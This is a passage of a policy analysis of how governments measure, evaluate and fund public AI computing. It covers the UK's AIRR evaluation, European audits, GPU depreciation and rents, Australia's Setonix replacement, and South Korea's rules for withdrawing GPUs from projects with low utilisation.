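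Ten days after the audit came out, the consultancy London Economics published a much more favourable report, commissioned by UKRI, on the same supercomputer. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) estimated that ARCHER2 had enabled more than £4.2 billion in benefits over five years, or £8.30 for every £1 of public funding. Both conclusions could be correct, because the consultants estimated what researchers had achieved with the machine, while the NAO examined how the government had planned its replacement. If ARCHER2 was as valuable as London Economics estimated, the 13-month gap is more serious.

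### Twelve audit offices, one questionnaire

For the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve members of EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices, compared how well their governments were prepared for AI. Israel's office led the work, and the other participants included the offices of France, Italy, Poland and Switzerland. The audit ran from May 2024 to December 2025 and used more than 92 questions on nine topics, including infrastructure.

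The auditors found that many of the countries were investing in computing capacity but still carrying out their plans. National cloud systems were common, although every country also relied on outside suppliers. The auditors warned that infrastructure could become a bottleneck where governments had not specified who was responsible for these mixed arrangements or how much computing they would need. They recommended that governments map their capacity and forecast demand, counting rented resources as well as their own.

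Differences in measurement limited the comparison between countries. An auditor can't rank a government that reports installed GPUs against one that reports orders or the value of a cloud contract. EUROSAI's members tried to reduce these problems by agreeing on the questions in advance and grouping the written answers under common terms, but some offices could not get answers to all the questions.

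The audit offices' powers and timetables also differed. Some offices can audit both central and local government, while the Swiss auditors had to treat the federal administration's AI strategy separately from a national one. At least one of the national reports behind the comparison dates from April 2023, more than a year before the joint work began. Governments can double their GPU count in a year, so that gap alone could change a country's position.

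Spending was also hard to trace. Fewer than half of the countries reported a clearly defined AI budget, and others included AI in wider spending on digital services. If a budget doesn't list computing separately, an auditor can't work out what a GPU-hour cost, even with perfect usage logs. EUROSAI recommended that governments report spending on infrastructure separately from spending on AI projects.

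The summary of the infrastructure findings gives no usage rates, so the audit is better evidence about why European figures are hard to compare than about how much the machines are used.

### How an auditor could test a utilisation figure

An auditor doesn't need to process a year of logs to test an operator's figure. Suppose an operator claims 85 per cent occupancy over a year. The auditor picks 400 combinations of a GPU and an hour at random, such as GPU 731 at 14:00 on 9 May, and looks up whether a user's job held that GPU at that time. For an occupancy rate *p* and a sample of *n*, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is

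√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 1.8 percentage points.

If the claim is correct, the sample result should fall between about 81.5 and 88.5 per cent in 19 cases out of 20. If the real rate is 75 per cent, the result will almost certainly be below that range. The auditor would exclude hours when a GPU was out of service and check the reasons for a few of those exclusions.

An auditor can detect GPUs that were bought but never installed by sampling serial numbers from the supplier's invoices and looking for each one in the scheduler's log. If 100 of 1,000 purchased GPUs are still in their boxes, a sample of 400 will include about 40 with no record in the log. A sample drawn from the log itself would miss all 100, because the log lists only GPUs that someone connected to the system.

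This test shows whether the operator calculated its percentage correctly, but not whether the log is genuine. To check the log, the auditor could also ask the users behind about 30 of the sampled jobs to confirm that they ran them. All this would take an expert a few weeks at most. The auditor could require the operator to provide the records, which a consultant usually can't.

### The evaluation of the AI Research Resource

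The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British programme that funds Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Its evaluation is one of the few studies that a government has commissioned specifically on public AI compute. London Economics won the £265,224 contract after a small competition, according to the award notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts. The contract is worth about 0.1 per cent of the £250 million programme.

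According to the notice, the consultants had to establish whether AIRR had improved access to compute and whether this had led to more scientific output, a skilled AI workforce, wider adoption of AI and safer AI. They also had to find out what had worked less well in delivering the programme.

The timing limited how many of those questions the consultants could answer. The contract ran from 12 February 2025 to 30 March 2026, but according to Narayan, the full service didn't open until July 2025, so London Economics had less than nine months of normal service to study. That was long enough to find out who gained access and how well the launch went, but many research projects need more time to publish a result, let alone affect the wider economy.

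The government describes the study as a baseline evaluation, which records early conditions so that later studies can measure change. Starting before the launch was an advantage. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises evaluators to think early about the baseline and what data already exist. For a computing facility, the baseline should include the GPU-hours available and used each month, the waiting times and the number of applications, because later evaluators can repeat these measurements more easily than they can repeat a survey of opinions about whether the launch succeeded.

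The consultants found that the launch had gone very well. Salmon reports that they called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" compared with the several years government infrastructure usually takes. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. A large majority of users who answered a survey said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access, and about two-fifths said access had led to innovations, new products or new services.

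### What 414 projects can show

Salmon's account of the evaluation gives the number of projects but not their GPU-hours or a rate of use. Neither can be worked out from the number of projects, because AIRR projects vary greatly in size, with limits from 10,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours. The total for the 414 projects would be 4.1 million GPU-hours if each had used 10,000 and 62.1 million if each had used 150,000.

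Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs could have supplied at most about 31.8 million GPU-hours between August 2025 and the end of March 2026. The 414 projects could therefore have needed 13 per cent of that capacity or nearly 200 per cent. The number of universities, 43, is more useful than the number of projects because it shows that access reached well beyond Bristol and Cambridge.

Later counts have the same weakness. Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs* reports that the Bristol machine supported more than 4,000 users in its first year. The larger number probably reflects real growth, but it covers a longer period and may include companies and public bodies as well as universities. An operator could also increase the number of projects by making each one smaller, without changing the hours used.

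The evaluation concluded that capacity was sufficient to meet demand in the period studied. That rules out a severe shortage, but a funder deciding how many GPUs to buy next also needs to know the occupancy rate, because a cluster can meet demand at 30 per cent occupancy or at 80 per cent with short queues.

London Economics also found early signs of change, writing that "demand indicators are starting to already appear constrained by system capacity". It linked this to new allocations, especially through Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund that invests in start-ups and gives them compute. The indicators could be applications, promised hours or waiting times. Waiting times would be the best evidence of a shortage, since projects may leave promised hours unused, as they did in South Korea. The finding also helps the department justify its plan to expand the programme twentyfold, which is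 another reason to publish the monthly figures behind the finding.

### The forecast of future demand

The government published a separate study of British demand for AI compute at the same time. Salmon attributes it to the consultancy Technopolis, but the page for its questionnaire, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, names both Technopolis and London Economics. The study puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in Nvidia H100s, and predicts 1.1 trillion by 2031. It estimates that national programmes meet around 15 per cent of current demand.

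Those figures are inconsistent. Supplying 33 billion GPU-hours in a year would take about 3.8 million H100s running continuously, more than 45 times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest. Fifteen per cent of that demand is about 5 billion GPU-hours, over 100 times Isambard-AI's maximum annual supply. Either the 15 per cent measures something else, such as a share of survey answers, or the total is far too high.

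Technopolis cautions that its survey probably overrepresents people who already use national facilities, because of how it invited responses. This bias would tend to exaggerate the share that public machines provide, but it can't explain a discrepancy of this size. A funder should resolve the discrepancy before using the forecast to decide how many GPUs to buy.

### Six pounds for every pound

A companion report to the evaluation gives a central estimate of six pounds in economic return for every pound of Britain's public investment in AI compute. The estimate covers AI compute investments more broadly, so it does not measure the return on Isambard-AI and Dawn specifically. Much of the benefit must also be a forecast, since the AIRR service had been open for less than a year and a half when the report came out.

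Salmon gives the estimate without the assumptions behind it, but any calculation of this kind depends on a few quantities. Let *G* be the total gains connected with the projects, *a* the share of those gains that would not have happened without the public machine, *d* a discount for gains that arrive later, and *C* the cost to the public. Then

return per pound = *G* × *a* × *d* / *C*.

Suppose a programme costs £100 million and its projects lead to gains of £1 billion, 60 per cent of which depended on the machine. If the gains arrive at once, the return is £6 per pound. The table shows how this invented result changes with the assumptions. It uses a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, as British appraisals have long done.

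| Assumption | Calculation, in £ million | Return per £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 600 / 100 | £6.00 |
| Gains arrive after ten years | 425 / 100 | £4.25 |
| Another £50 million in public grants paid for the researchers | 600 / 150 | £4.00 |
| Only 30% of the gains depended on the machine | 300 / 100 | £3.00 |
| All three changes | 213 / 150 | £1.42 |

The share *a* is usually the hardest to establish. A researcher who couldn't use Isambard-AI might have rented GPUs, used a university cluster, run a smaller experiment or given up. The whole result depends on the public machine only if the researcher would have given up. People who received free computing may also sincerely overestimate how much they needed it.

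At a ratio of six, the public would lose money only if the consultants had overestimated the benefits more than sixfold, assuming they counted the costs correctly. But the table shows that a few plausible changes can use up most of that margin.

Even an accurate ratio would not show that people used the machines well, because the return can be high while much of the hardware is idle, particularly if a few very successful projects account for most of the gains. Suppose the £100 million cluster in the example was half empty, and a £60 million cluster could have run the same projects. The smaller cluster would have returned £10 per pound, but the larger one still returned £6.

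The NAO found that officials don't rely mainly on such ratios when they choose between research facilities, because the benefits of individual proposals are hard to value in money. Ratios from different studies are also hard to compare. London Economics' figure of £8.30 for ARCHER2 doesn't show that general science is a better investment than AI, since the two studies may count different costs and benefits. Similarly, the NAO reports about £53 of financial impact for each pound of its own net spending, but that figure is no basis for choosing between funding auditors and funding supercomputers.

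### Users judging a free service

The survey results need similar care because AIRR is free for researchers, as the UK government noted in January 2026 when it announced £36 million to expand the Cambridge centre. Users who say that the benefits outweighed the time and resources they put in are therefore not weighing those benefits against the cost to the taxpayer.

If GPU time costs £2 an hour, a project with 10,000 GPU-hours receives £20,000 of computing. If the application took £1,000 of a researcher's time, the researcher can truthfully say that a result worth £5,000 justified the effort, even though the public spent four times what the result was worth. Evaluators would learn more by asking users how many hours they would have bought at the market price.

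The response rate matters as well. Suppose a machine has 1,000 users, 250 answer a survey, and 100 of those (40 per cent) report a new product or innovation. The share among all users could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of the non-respondents had one, to 85 per cent, if all of them did. People with a success to report are probably more likely to reply, so the real share may well be below 40 per cent. A survey of users also leaves out anyone who failed to get access or gave up applying.

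Average satisfaction scores can also hide differences between groups of users. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the programme is also for small and medium-sized companies. If most survey responses came from universities, high overall satisfaction would be weak evidence that the service works for small companies.

### Independence and publication

London Economics competed for the contract and had no role in running the machines, but the government was paying it to evaluate the government's own programme. The firm has also worked on several related studies. It evaluated ARCHER2 with support from Technopolis, and the two firms worked together on the demand study. This repeated work gives them expertise that a newcomer would lack, but also a reason to keep the client happy. There is no sign that this changed the results. Publishing the data would let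 other researchers test the results.

The department also controlled when the findings were published. The evaluation contract ended in March 2026, but Salmon reported the publication at the end of November, eight months later. The ARCHER2 study took about four months. The title page of London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (2025) is dated November, and UKRI's evaluation appeared the following March. Checking a long report takes time, but eight months is a large part of the period in which findings about a service's first months are useful.

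The government did not wait for the evaluation before making important spending decisions. It promised its twentyfold expansion in 2025, while the evaluation was under way, and announced the Cambridge upgrade two months before the contract ended. In April 2026, Narayan told parliament that the government was investing up to £2 billion in public compute by 2030. Officials may have seen drafts, but parliament and outside researchers could not use the findings to question those plans.

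The pressure on capacity could at least make the next evaluation more rigorous. While there was room for almost everyone, few good applicants would have been turned away, so London Economics had no obvious comparison group of similar researchers without access. As competition grows, an evaluator could compare projects that narrowly won GPU time with those that narrowly missed it. If both groups published and invented at about the same rate two years later, the machine would have made less difference than its users believed. For this comparison, the department would need to keep unsuccessful applicants' scores and contact details from now on.

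## Hardware that loses value quickly

A building that opens a year late loses little of its value, because it lasts for decades. Amazon spreads the cost of its buildings over up to 40 years. At 40 years, an empty year uses up a fortieth of the price, or £2.5 million for a £100 million building. A funder that expects to keep its GPUs for five years loses a fifth of their price in an idle year, or £20 million for £100 million worth of GPUs.

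GPUs age faster than the rest of an AI data centre, and racks of them make up most of its construction cost, according to estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). The paper also estimates, with a considerable margin of error, that an owner who rented out the GPUs at current on-demand prices would recover the whole investment in about a year. At those prices, a centre left idle for a year would lose income roughly equal to the cost of the entire centre. Public programmes seldom charge on-demand prices, but those prices indicate what the unused hours would have been worth to someone else.

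### Wear, depreciation and obsolescence

GPUs wear out slowly. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites replacement records from Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois. Its operators replaced about 0.36 per cent of the A100s and 0.82 per cent of the H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements in less than five months, so the true annual rate could plausibly be between 0.1 and 3 per cent.

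A much higher figure, 9 per cent a year, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, during which faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. But Meta was counting interruptions, and Zeoli points out that engineers can clear most memory errors without replacing the card. Cloud companies also keep GPUs for a long time. Google retired its last P100s, a chip from 2016, in September 2026, and Microsoft retired its V100s eight years after their launch. According to Zeoli, neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working.

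Depreciation in company accounts is an estimate that spreads the purchase price over the years in which the owner expects to use the equipment. Most large buyers use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

annual charge = (*P* − *R*) / *L*

where *P* is the price, *R* the expected resale value at the end and *L* the useful life in years. If GPU servers cost $1 billion and will have no resale value, the charge is $167 million a year over six years or $200 million over five, as Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, calculates.

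Under American accounting rules, depreciation begins only when the owner puts the equipment into service. GPUs that sit in their boxes for six months therefore add nothing to depreciation during that time, and a funder can't use the depreciation charge to detect the delay. National Law Review reports that the largest cloud companies hold more than $100 billion in assets not yet in service.

GPUs also lose value because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity. If a new chip does three times as much work per unit of power, the old one still runs as fast as before, but a site with a fixed power supply could triple its output by replacing it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) defines this kind of loss as the rate at which an asset's rental value falls with age. If the value falls by the same fraction *d* every year, then

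value after *t* years = *P* × (1 − *d*)^*t*.

If a GPU worth $100 when new loses 30 per cent of its value each year, it is worth $70 after one year, $49 after two and $34 after three. The dollar loss is largest in the first year, when public machines tend to be least used.

### Useful lives in company accounts

The large cloud companies now usually spread the cost of servers over five or six years. The table shows the periods Sean found in their latest annual reports.

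| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years; five for some equipment | Cut from six to five for that equipment in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most servers extended to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Extended from five in January 2023 |

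These periods used to be shorter. Amazon assumed three years until January 2020, according to theCUBE Research. Amazon is also the only one of the seven companies in Hudson Labs' table of recent changes that shortened a useful life, citing the faster pace of AI development. The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025, while an extension Meta made on the same day reduced its own depreciation by $2.9 billion.

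Companies can legitimately assign different useful lives to similar equipment. Cooper (2026) explains in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that accounting rules base useful life on how long each company expects to use an asset, and companies have different replacement plans. A company that sells its servers after three years should also deduct their expected resale value, which narrows the gap between its annual charges and those of a company that keeps its servers longer. Mistaken estimates tend to surface later, because a company that retires equipment early has to record the loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges for early retirements when it shortened its estimates of useful life.

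A government can use these periods as a rough guide, but none of the companies reports GPUs separately from other servers. Five years is a reasonable assumption for the calculations below. A public machine's actual life also depends on how long the manufacturer supports it and whether anyone pays for a replacement.

### Resale prices and rents

Second-hand prices suggest that GPUs lose value much faster than the accounts show. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected eBay prices for two older Nvidia GPUs. By March 2026, a V100 from 2018 cost $60, having lost 99.4 per cent of its original price, or about 48 per cent a year on average. An A100 from 2020 cost $1,900, having lost 84.2 per cent, or about 27 per cent a year. The study found that the loss speeds up with age, so a constant rate is only an approximation. In August 2026, Sahdev wrote that a GPU is close to scrap within about eight years,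 which fits the V100's resale price.

Yet people still rent V100s. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) gives a median listed price of $0.99 an hour in November 2026, so about 60 hours of rent equals the card's resale price. The rent also has to cover the server, electricity, building and staff. The resale price of a loose card therefore understates the value of a cluster that is already running.

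Rents for the H100, which companies have used widely since 2023, fell steeply and then recovered.

| Date | Price per GPU-hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8.00 | Market rent |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot (short-term) |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| November 2026 | $3.92 | Median on-demand listing |

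The last price comes from Sarı and the others from Zeoli. Contract prices are usually lower than on-demand prices, so only rows with the same type of price are comparable. One-year contract prices rose by 38 per cent in five months, while the spot price in September 2026 was still well below its level in early 2025.

The shortage of computing seems to have supported rental prices for GPUs that are three to six years old more than for the oldest ones. Amazon rented out A100s for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and Zeoli puts the 2026 price at $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18 per cent a year. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (2026) reports that A100 rents rose by 15 per cent in the first months of 2026. For GPUs from before 2020, Sarı's median price fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026.

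### Obsolete in three years, or still useful after nine

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry, the best-known critic of long useful lives, estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips roughly every year, so a six-year-old GPU may compete with several better ones. Some sceptics expect GPUs to be obsolete within two or three years. An unnamed Google engineer put their service life at one to three years in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Recent prices supported the sceptics when Burry made his estimate, as one-year rents for H100s had just fallen to $1.70.

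Prices since then have supported the view that GPUs hold their value for longer. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Its chief executive also said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, they were immediately rebooked at 95 per cent of the original price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2025 that A100s shipped six years earlier were still fully used, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. The A100 came out in May 2020, so they were at most five and a half years old. Both companies benefit if customers and lenders believe that GPUs last. However, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, also found that H100 contracts were being renewed at rates agreed two or three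 years earlier.

SemiAnalysis explains that demand for running AI models grew faster than supply, so the price of H100s didn't fall, although most people in the market had expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs to make them cheap. Memory prices then rose so sharply that new servers became more expensive and some companies delayed their purchases. Owners can also move GPUs from training large models to less demanding work, which is theCUBE Research's main argument that GPUs have long useful lives.

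GPU rental prices in 2026 are good evidence against the claim that every GPU is obsolete in three years. They are weaker evidence about a GPU bought today, because the shortage may end before that GPU is three years old. Rajgopal (2026) adds in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip can still work without having been a good investment. New chips may need new buildings, power supplies and cooling, so an owner may keep old ones running only because the site can't take their replacements.

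Even when hardware has a long life, its early years are usually the most valuable. Zeoli estimates that an H100 rented out 70 per cent of the time earned a net income of $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. The H100 cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network. If it earns about $12,000 in each of the next three years, about half of its six-year total will have come from the first two.

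For a public machine with a fixed five-year life, the share of total value that falls within the first *t* years is

(1 − (1 − *d*)^*t*) / (1 − (1 − *d*)^5).

If the value of an hour doesn't fall, the share is *t*/5. The table compares that case with the 18 per cent annual fall in A100 rents and with a fall of 50 per cent, close to what the sceptics expect.

| Yearly fall in the value of an hour | First 6 months | First 12 months | First 18 months |
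|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 18% | 15% | 29% | 41% |
| 50% | 30% | 52% | 67% |

A funder doesn't have to settle the argument before acting on idle GPUs, because an idle first year wastes between a fifth and half of the machine's value.

### The cost of a used GPU-hour

A GPU kept for *L* years exists for 8,760 × *L* hours. If *a* is its availability, *u* its occupancy and *K* the total cost over its life, then

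cost per used GPU-hour = *K* / (8,760 × *L* × *a* × *u*).

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses nearly the same formula for depreciation cost, with a single utilisation rate instead of *a* and *u*. If the total cost stays the same, doubling occupancy halves the cost of each used hour, because *u* is in the denominator.

South Korea's 2026 purchase contracts came to 2.0793 trillion won for 9,704 GPUs, or about 214 million won each. Over five years, that is about 3.6 million won a month per GPU. The contracts also cover installation and operation. The companies keep about a third of the GPUs for their own business. Dividing the whole price among the 6,376 that the state will use gives about 326 million won each, or 5.4 million a month.

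The next table uses the lower price, a five-year life and an assumed availability of 95 per cent.

| Occupancy | Used hours over five years | Cost per used GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10,400 | 20,600 won |
| 50% | 20,800 | 10,300 won |
| 80% | 33,300 | 6,400 won |
| 100% | 41,600 | 5,100 won |

Raising occupancy from 25 to 50 per cent saves 10,300 won per used hour, twice as much as raising it from 50 to 100 per cent. The largest savings therefore come from making more use of GPUs that are barely used, and a funder has little to gain by raising a busy cluster's occupancy towards 100 per cent. Busy GPUs also draw more electricity, but this hardly changes the result. If every used hour added 200 won to the bill, doubling occupancy from 25 per cent would still cut the cost per used hour by 49.5 per cent.

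The formula also works with device activity, but it then gives the cost of an hour of computing. If the ministry's rates for the GPUs bought in 2025 measure device activity, then at the 2026 price an active hour would cost about 19,200 won with March's rate of 26.8 per cent and about 10,000 won with September's 51.5 per cent.

### Waiting before and after delivery

한 reported that about six months passed between contract and allocation for the 2025 purchase, and that use took another five months to reach roughly 50 per cent. If the 2026 purchase follows the same pattern, projects will receive their GPUs in late December 2026 and use will reach 50 per cent in late May 2027. These dates are probably optimistic, since some of the GPUs aren't due until February and the ministry had no allocation plan in mid-October.

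A GPU's five years in the data centre begin when it arrives, so time spent waiting for delivery doesn't use them up. Multiplying the eleven months by 3.6 million won, which gives a loss of 39 million won per GPU, therefore overstates the loss. Waiting for delivery does delay researchers' results, and it means the next generation of chips will appear earlier in the machine's life. The state also had 1.04 trillion won tied up in advance payments, which would cost about 16 billion won over six months at an assumed interest rate of 3 per cent a year.

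Computing time that goes unused after the GPUs are delivered can't be recovered. The slow rise in use wastes less of it than complete idleness would, because the GPUs do some work. If use climbs steadily from 26.8 to 51.5 per cent over five months, the shortfall compared with running at 51.5 per cent throughout is equivalent to about 1.2 months at that rate. It's unclear from the reported six months how long the GPUs were on site before allocation, so the table includes three possibilities.

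| Months before delivery | Months from delivery to allocation | Months of normal use lost, with the slow start | Cost per GPU | Cost for the state's 6,376 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 4 million won | 27 billion won |
| 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 15 million won | 96 billion won |
| 0 | 6 | 7.2 | 26 million won | 164 billion won |

The same eleven-month delay can therefore waste either 2 or 12 per cent of the price. To tell which, a funder needs the delivery date of each batch, not just the contract date and the date of first use. Both figures are also based on every month being equally valuable. If the value of an hour falls with age, the lost months are worth more than the average month.

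In the 2026 purchase, companies had received 2,608 GPUs by 8 October, but regular service won't begin before 2027. If those GPUs did no work for the rest of the year, the state would lose about 26 billion won of their five-year value. The trial service, which uses 480 GPUs for 43 days, would use at most 9 per cent of that GPU time. The actual loss may be smaller, because some of the delivered GPUs may belong to the companies, which can use them sooner. Engineers also need part of the time to install and test the machines.

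### Late reports and missing dates

The first annual report on a machine with a five-year life can't appear until a fifth of that life is over. If the operator takes another six months to publish it, 30 per cent of the machine's life has gone, along with 41 per cent of its lifetime rental value if rents fall by 18 per cent a year. The evaluation of Britain's AI Research Resource came out about 16 months after the full service opened, which is more than a quarter of a five-year life. Reports that late can improve the next purchase, but they are much less useful for improving how the current machine is run.

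Monthly usage figures would be worth far more than they cost to produce. At 3.6 million won per GPU per month, the 6,376 South Korean GPUs cost about 23 billion won a month. If an allocation problem halved their use and the ministry noticed after a year instead of a month, the extra 11 months would waste about 125 billion won.

GPU counts also don't show how much service life the hardware has left. A country with 10,000 new GPUs that it plans to replace after five years has 438 million GPU-hours left. If the GPUs are already four years old, it has 88 million, but the official total is 10,000 in both cases. A falling TOP500 rank is a rough sign of a machine's age, but most clusters aren't on the list.

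South Korea's target of 50,000 state GPUs by 2028 counts old and new GPUs equally. The first GPUs from the 2025 purchase reached users in February 2026, so by the end of 2028 they will have used up more than half of a five-year life. Converting the total into B200 equivalents would adjust for performance but not for remaining life. The ministry could show how much life remains by publishing, for each model, the number of GPUs, the date they entered service and the date it expects to retire them.

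### Setonix and the cost of replacement

Australia's most powerful supercomputer, Setonix, is close to the end of this cycle. It came online in 2022, and its supported life ends in 2028. The Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre in Perth runs it for researchers and government bodies. According to Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* (2026), the centre's chief executive, Mark Stickells, told a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that without a funding decision, the machine faced "a winding down and a closure".

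Setonix cost A$48 million to build, and Stickells expects a replacement to cost four to five times as much, or A$192–240 million. Spread over six years, the cost would rise from A$8 million a year to A$32–40 million. Pawsey and National Computational Infrastructure, which runs Australia's other large research machine, Gadi, told the inquiry that current funding would buy a smaller replacement for Gadi and none for Setonix. Both organisations are asking for money, but the Australian government has not announced funding for a successor.

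A funder that sets aside only the original purchase price to replace its GPUs may have to accept a smaller machine. Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia has told large customers to expect prices more than 15 per cent higher on servers shipping in early 2027, because memory costs more. Sahdev argued that a GPU's replacement will cost less than the original, because computing becomes cheaper every year. The cost of a given amount of computing has fallen over the long run, but relying on a cheaper replacement is risky for a budget in 2026.

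There is also little time to replace Setonix. Stickells said it would have been better to decide in 2025 and called 2027 "absolutely critical". The government gave Pawsey its upgrade money in 2018, four years before Setonix came online. At that pace, a successor funded at the start of 2027 would come online in 2031, about three years after support for Setonix ends. Isambard-AI took just under two years from the announcement of the award to regular users. Even at that speed, Setonix's successor would open around the end of 2028, leaving researchers almost no time to move their work.

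## Rules tied to utilisation

South Korea has set a utilisation threshold below which projects can lose their state-provided GPUs to other projects. On 26 November 2026 its purchasing agency, NIPA, announced the terms for 2027, when the state will have 16,832 GPUs to allocate, as 이 reported. If a project's use stays below 20 per cent for two consecutive months, the project must explain why, and after a review NIPA can withdraw the GPUs and reassign them. Before allocating GPUs, NIPA will also assess whether applicants have the training data and staff they need.

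Britain puts a time limit on allocations, China screens new data centres before construction, and India plans to pay for GPU time whether or not anyone uses it.

### Withdrawal in South Korea before the threshold

NIPA could already withdraw GPUs before November. Under the April 2026 guide for applicants, a project that used its GPUs less than planned would first get a notice and could then lose them. An expert committee would review withdrawals. The call for companies a month earlier, 과학기술정보통신부's *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 모집(26-1차) (산업계 대상) 공고문* (2026), allowed withdrawal only if use was also below "a certain level", which it did not specify.

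Measuring a project against its own plan suits teams that need GPUs in bursts, because they can state this in the plan. But a team can avoid falling short by planning for light use, and officials have to judge every case separately. A fixed threshold of 20 per cent is easier to apply, but it takes no account of the plan until the review.

The announcement, as 이 reported it, doesn't define "use". But the April guide bans programs such as "GPU Burn" that push up utilisation without doing AI work. Such programs raise device activity but not occupancy, so the threshold almost certainly refers to some form of device activity.

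The guide also rewards heavy users. At the mid-term check, the programme offers idle GPUs to users whose utilisation rate was at least 70 per cent in the previous month, and ranks those users by the sum of their GPUs' rates. This ranking favours large projects. A project with 128 GPUs at 70 per cent scores the equivalent of about 90 fully used GPUs, while one with 16 GPUs at 100 per cent scores 16. Experts review the choice and could correct for this.

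In the largest known reallocation, the ministry transferred the 2,232 GPUs it had reserved for foundation-model teams to companies, universities and institutes. These GPUs were an idle reserve, so the ministry didn't have to take them from a working project. At the 2026 purchase price, leaving that many GPUs unused costs about 8 billion won a month. The ministry has not published separate utilisation rates for the transferred GPUs, so the effect of the transfer is unknown.

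남 and 한 reported that the parliamentarian Kim Woo-young planned to ask how many of the rented GPUs the government had withdrawn and reassigned. No such count seems to be public, so it is unclear how often, if ever, the government has taken GPUs from a project because of low use.

### Testing the 20 per cent threshold

The table applies the new threshold to three invented teams with the same number of GPUs.

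| Team | Use in months 1 to 6 | Average | Below 20% for two months running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains in bursts | 90%, 0%, 0%, 90%, 0%, 0% | 30% | Yes, after month 3 |
| Works steadily | 21% every month | 21% | No |
| Runs a little every second month | 0%, 20%, 0%, 20%, 0%, 20% | 10% | No |

The first team keeps its GPUs busy three times as much as the third, but only the first has to explain its usage. A small laboratory could plausibly show the first team's pattern if it trains a model for a month and then spends two months studying the results and preparing new data.

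Whether a gap in use triggers a review also depends on when in the month it starts. Suppose a team runs its GPUs at 90 per cent except for one 50-day gap, and every month has 30 days. If the gap starts on the 6th, the team works for only five days in each of two months, so its rate is 15 per cent in both, which triggers a review. If the gap starts on the 16th, the rates over three months are 45, 0 and 75 per cent, which does not trigger one. A rolling 90-day average would treat both gaps alike, and would also avoid triggering a review of the team that trains in bursts.

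A longer window, however, lets unused GPUs sit idle for longer. Even under the two-month rule, a team that never starts will hold its GPUs for two months plus the review period. If the review takes a month, 16 idle GPUs will have cost the state about 170 million won. The delay is most serious for short allocations. Companies that applied in March 2026 could receive GPUs from April and had to finish by 31 July. Had the new threshold applied, officials could have identified an idle project at the beginning of June and reassigned its GPUs in July, leaving the next user a few weeks.

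The 20 per cent threshold is well below the September average of about 52 per cent, so it should catch only projects that are badly underusing their GPUs. Its effect on the average depends on how many GPUs those projects hold. If NIPA reclaimed a tenth of all GPUs and new users ran them at 50 per cent, the national average would rise by three to five percentage points. The published figures for the rented GPUs don't show how many are below 20 per cent, because their lowest band runs from 0 to 50 per cent.

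### How teams can respond to a target

A rule based on device activity can favour inefficient code. Suppose two teams have the same amount of training to do each month. One has tuned its program and finishes in 120 hours, or 17 per cent of a 30-day month. The other hasn't, and needs 240 hours, or 33 per cent. If the threshold lies between those figures, the efficient team fails and the inefficient one passes. The efficient team could use the spare hours for more experiments, but if it has none worth running, the easiest way to meet the threshold is to leave its program slow.

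The ban on GPU Burn doesn't help here because it doesn't cover training, however slow. It also wouldn't easily catch a team that trains a model nobody needs, which is hard to distinguish from deliberately falsified activity.

Rules based on occupancy or allocation create a different problem, because they favour hoarding. On a shared cluster, a researcher who works for eight hours and then releases a GPU has occupied it for a third of the day. A colleague who does the same work but keeps the GPU for 24 hours has three times the occupancy, even though nobody else could use it during the 16 idle hours. An agency that must report full allocation has a similar reason to hand out every GPU quickly, even to projects that aren't ready.

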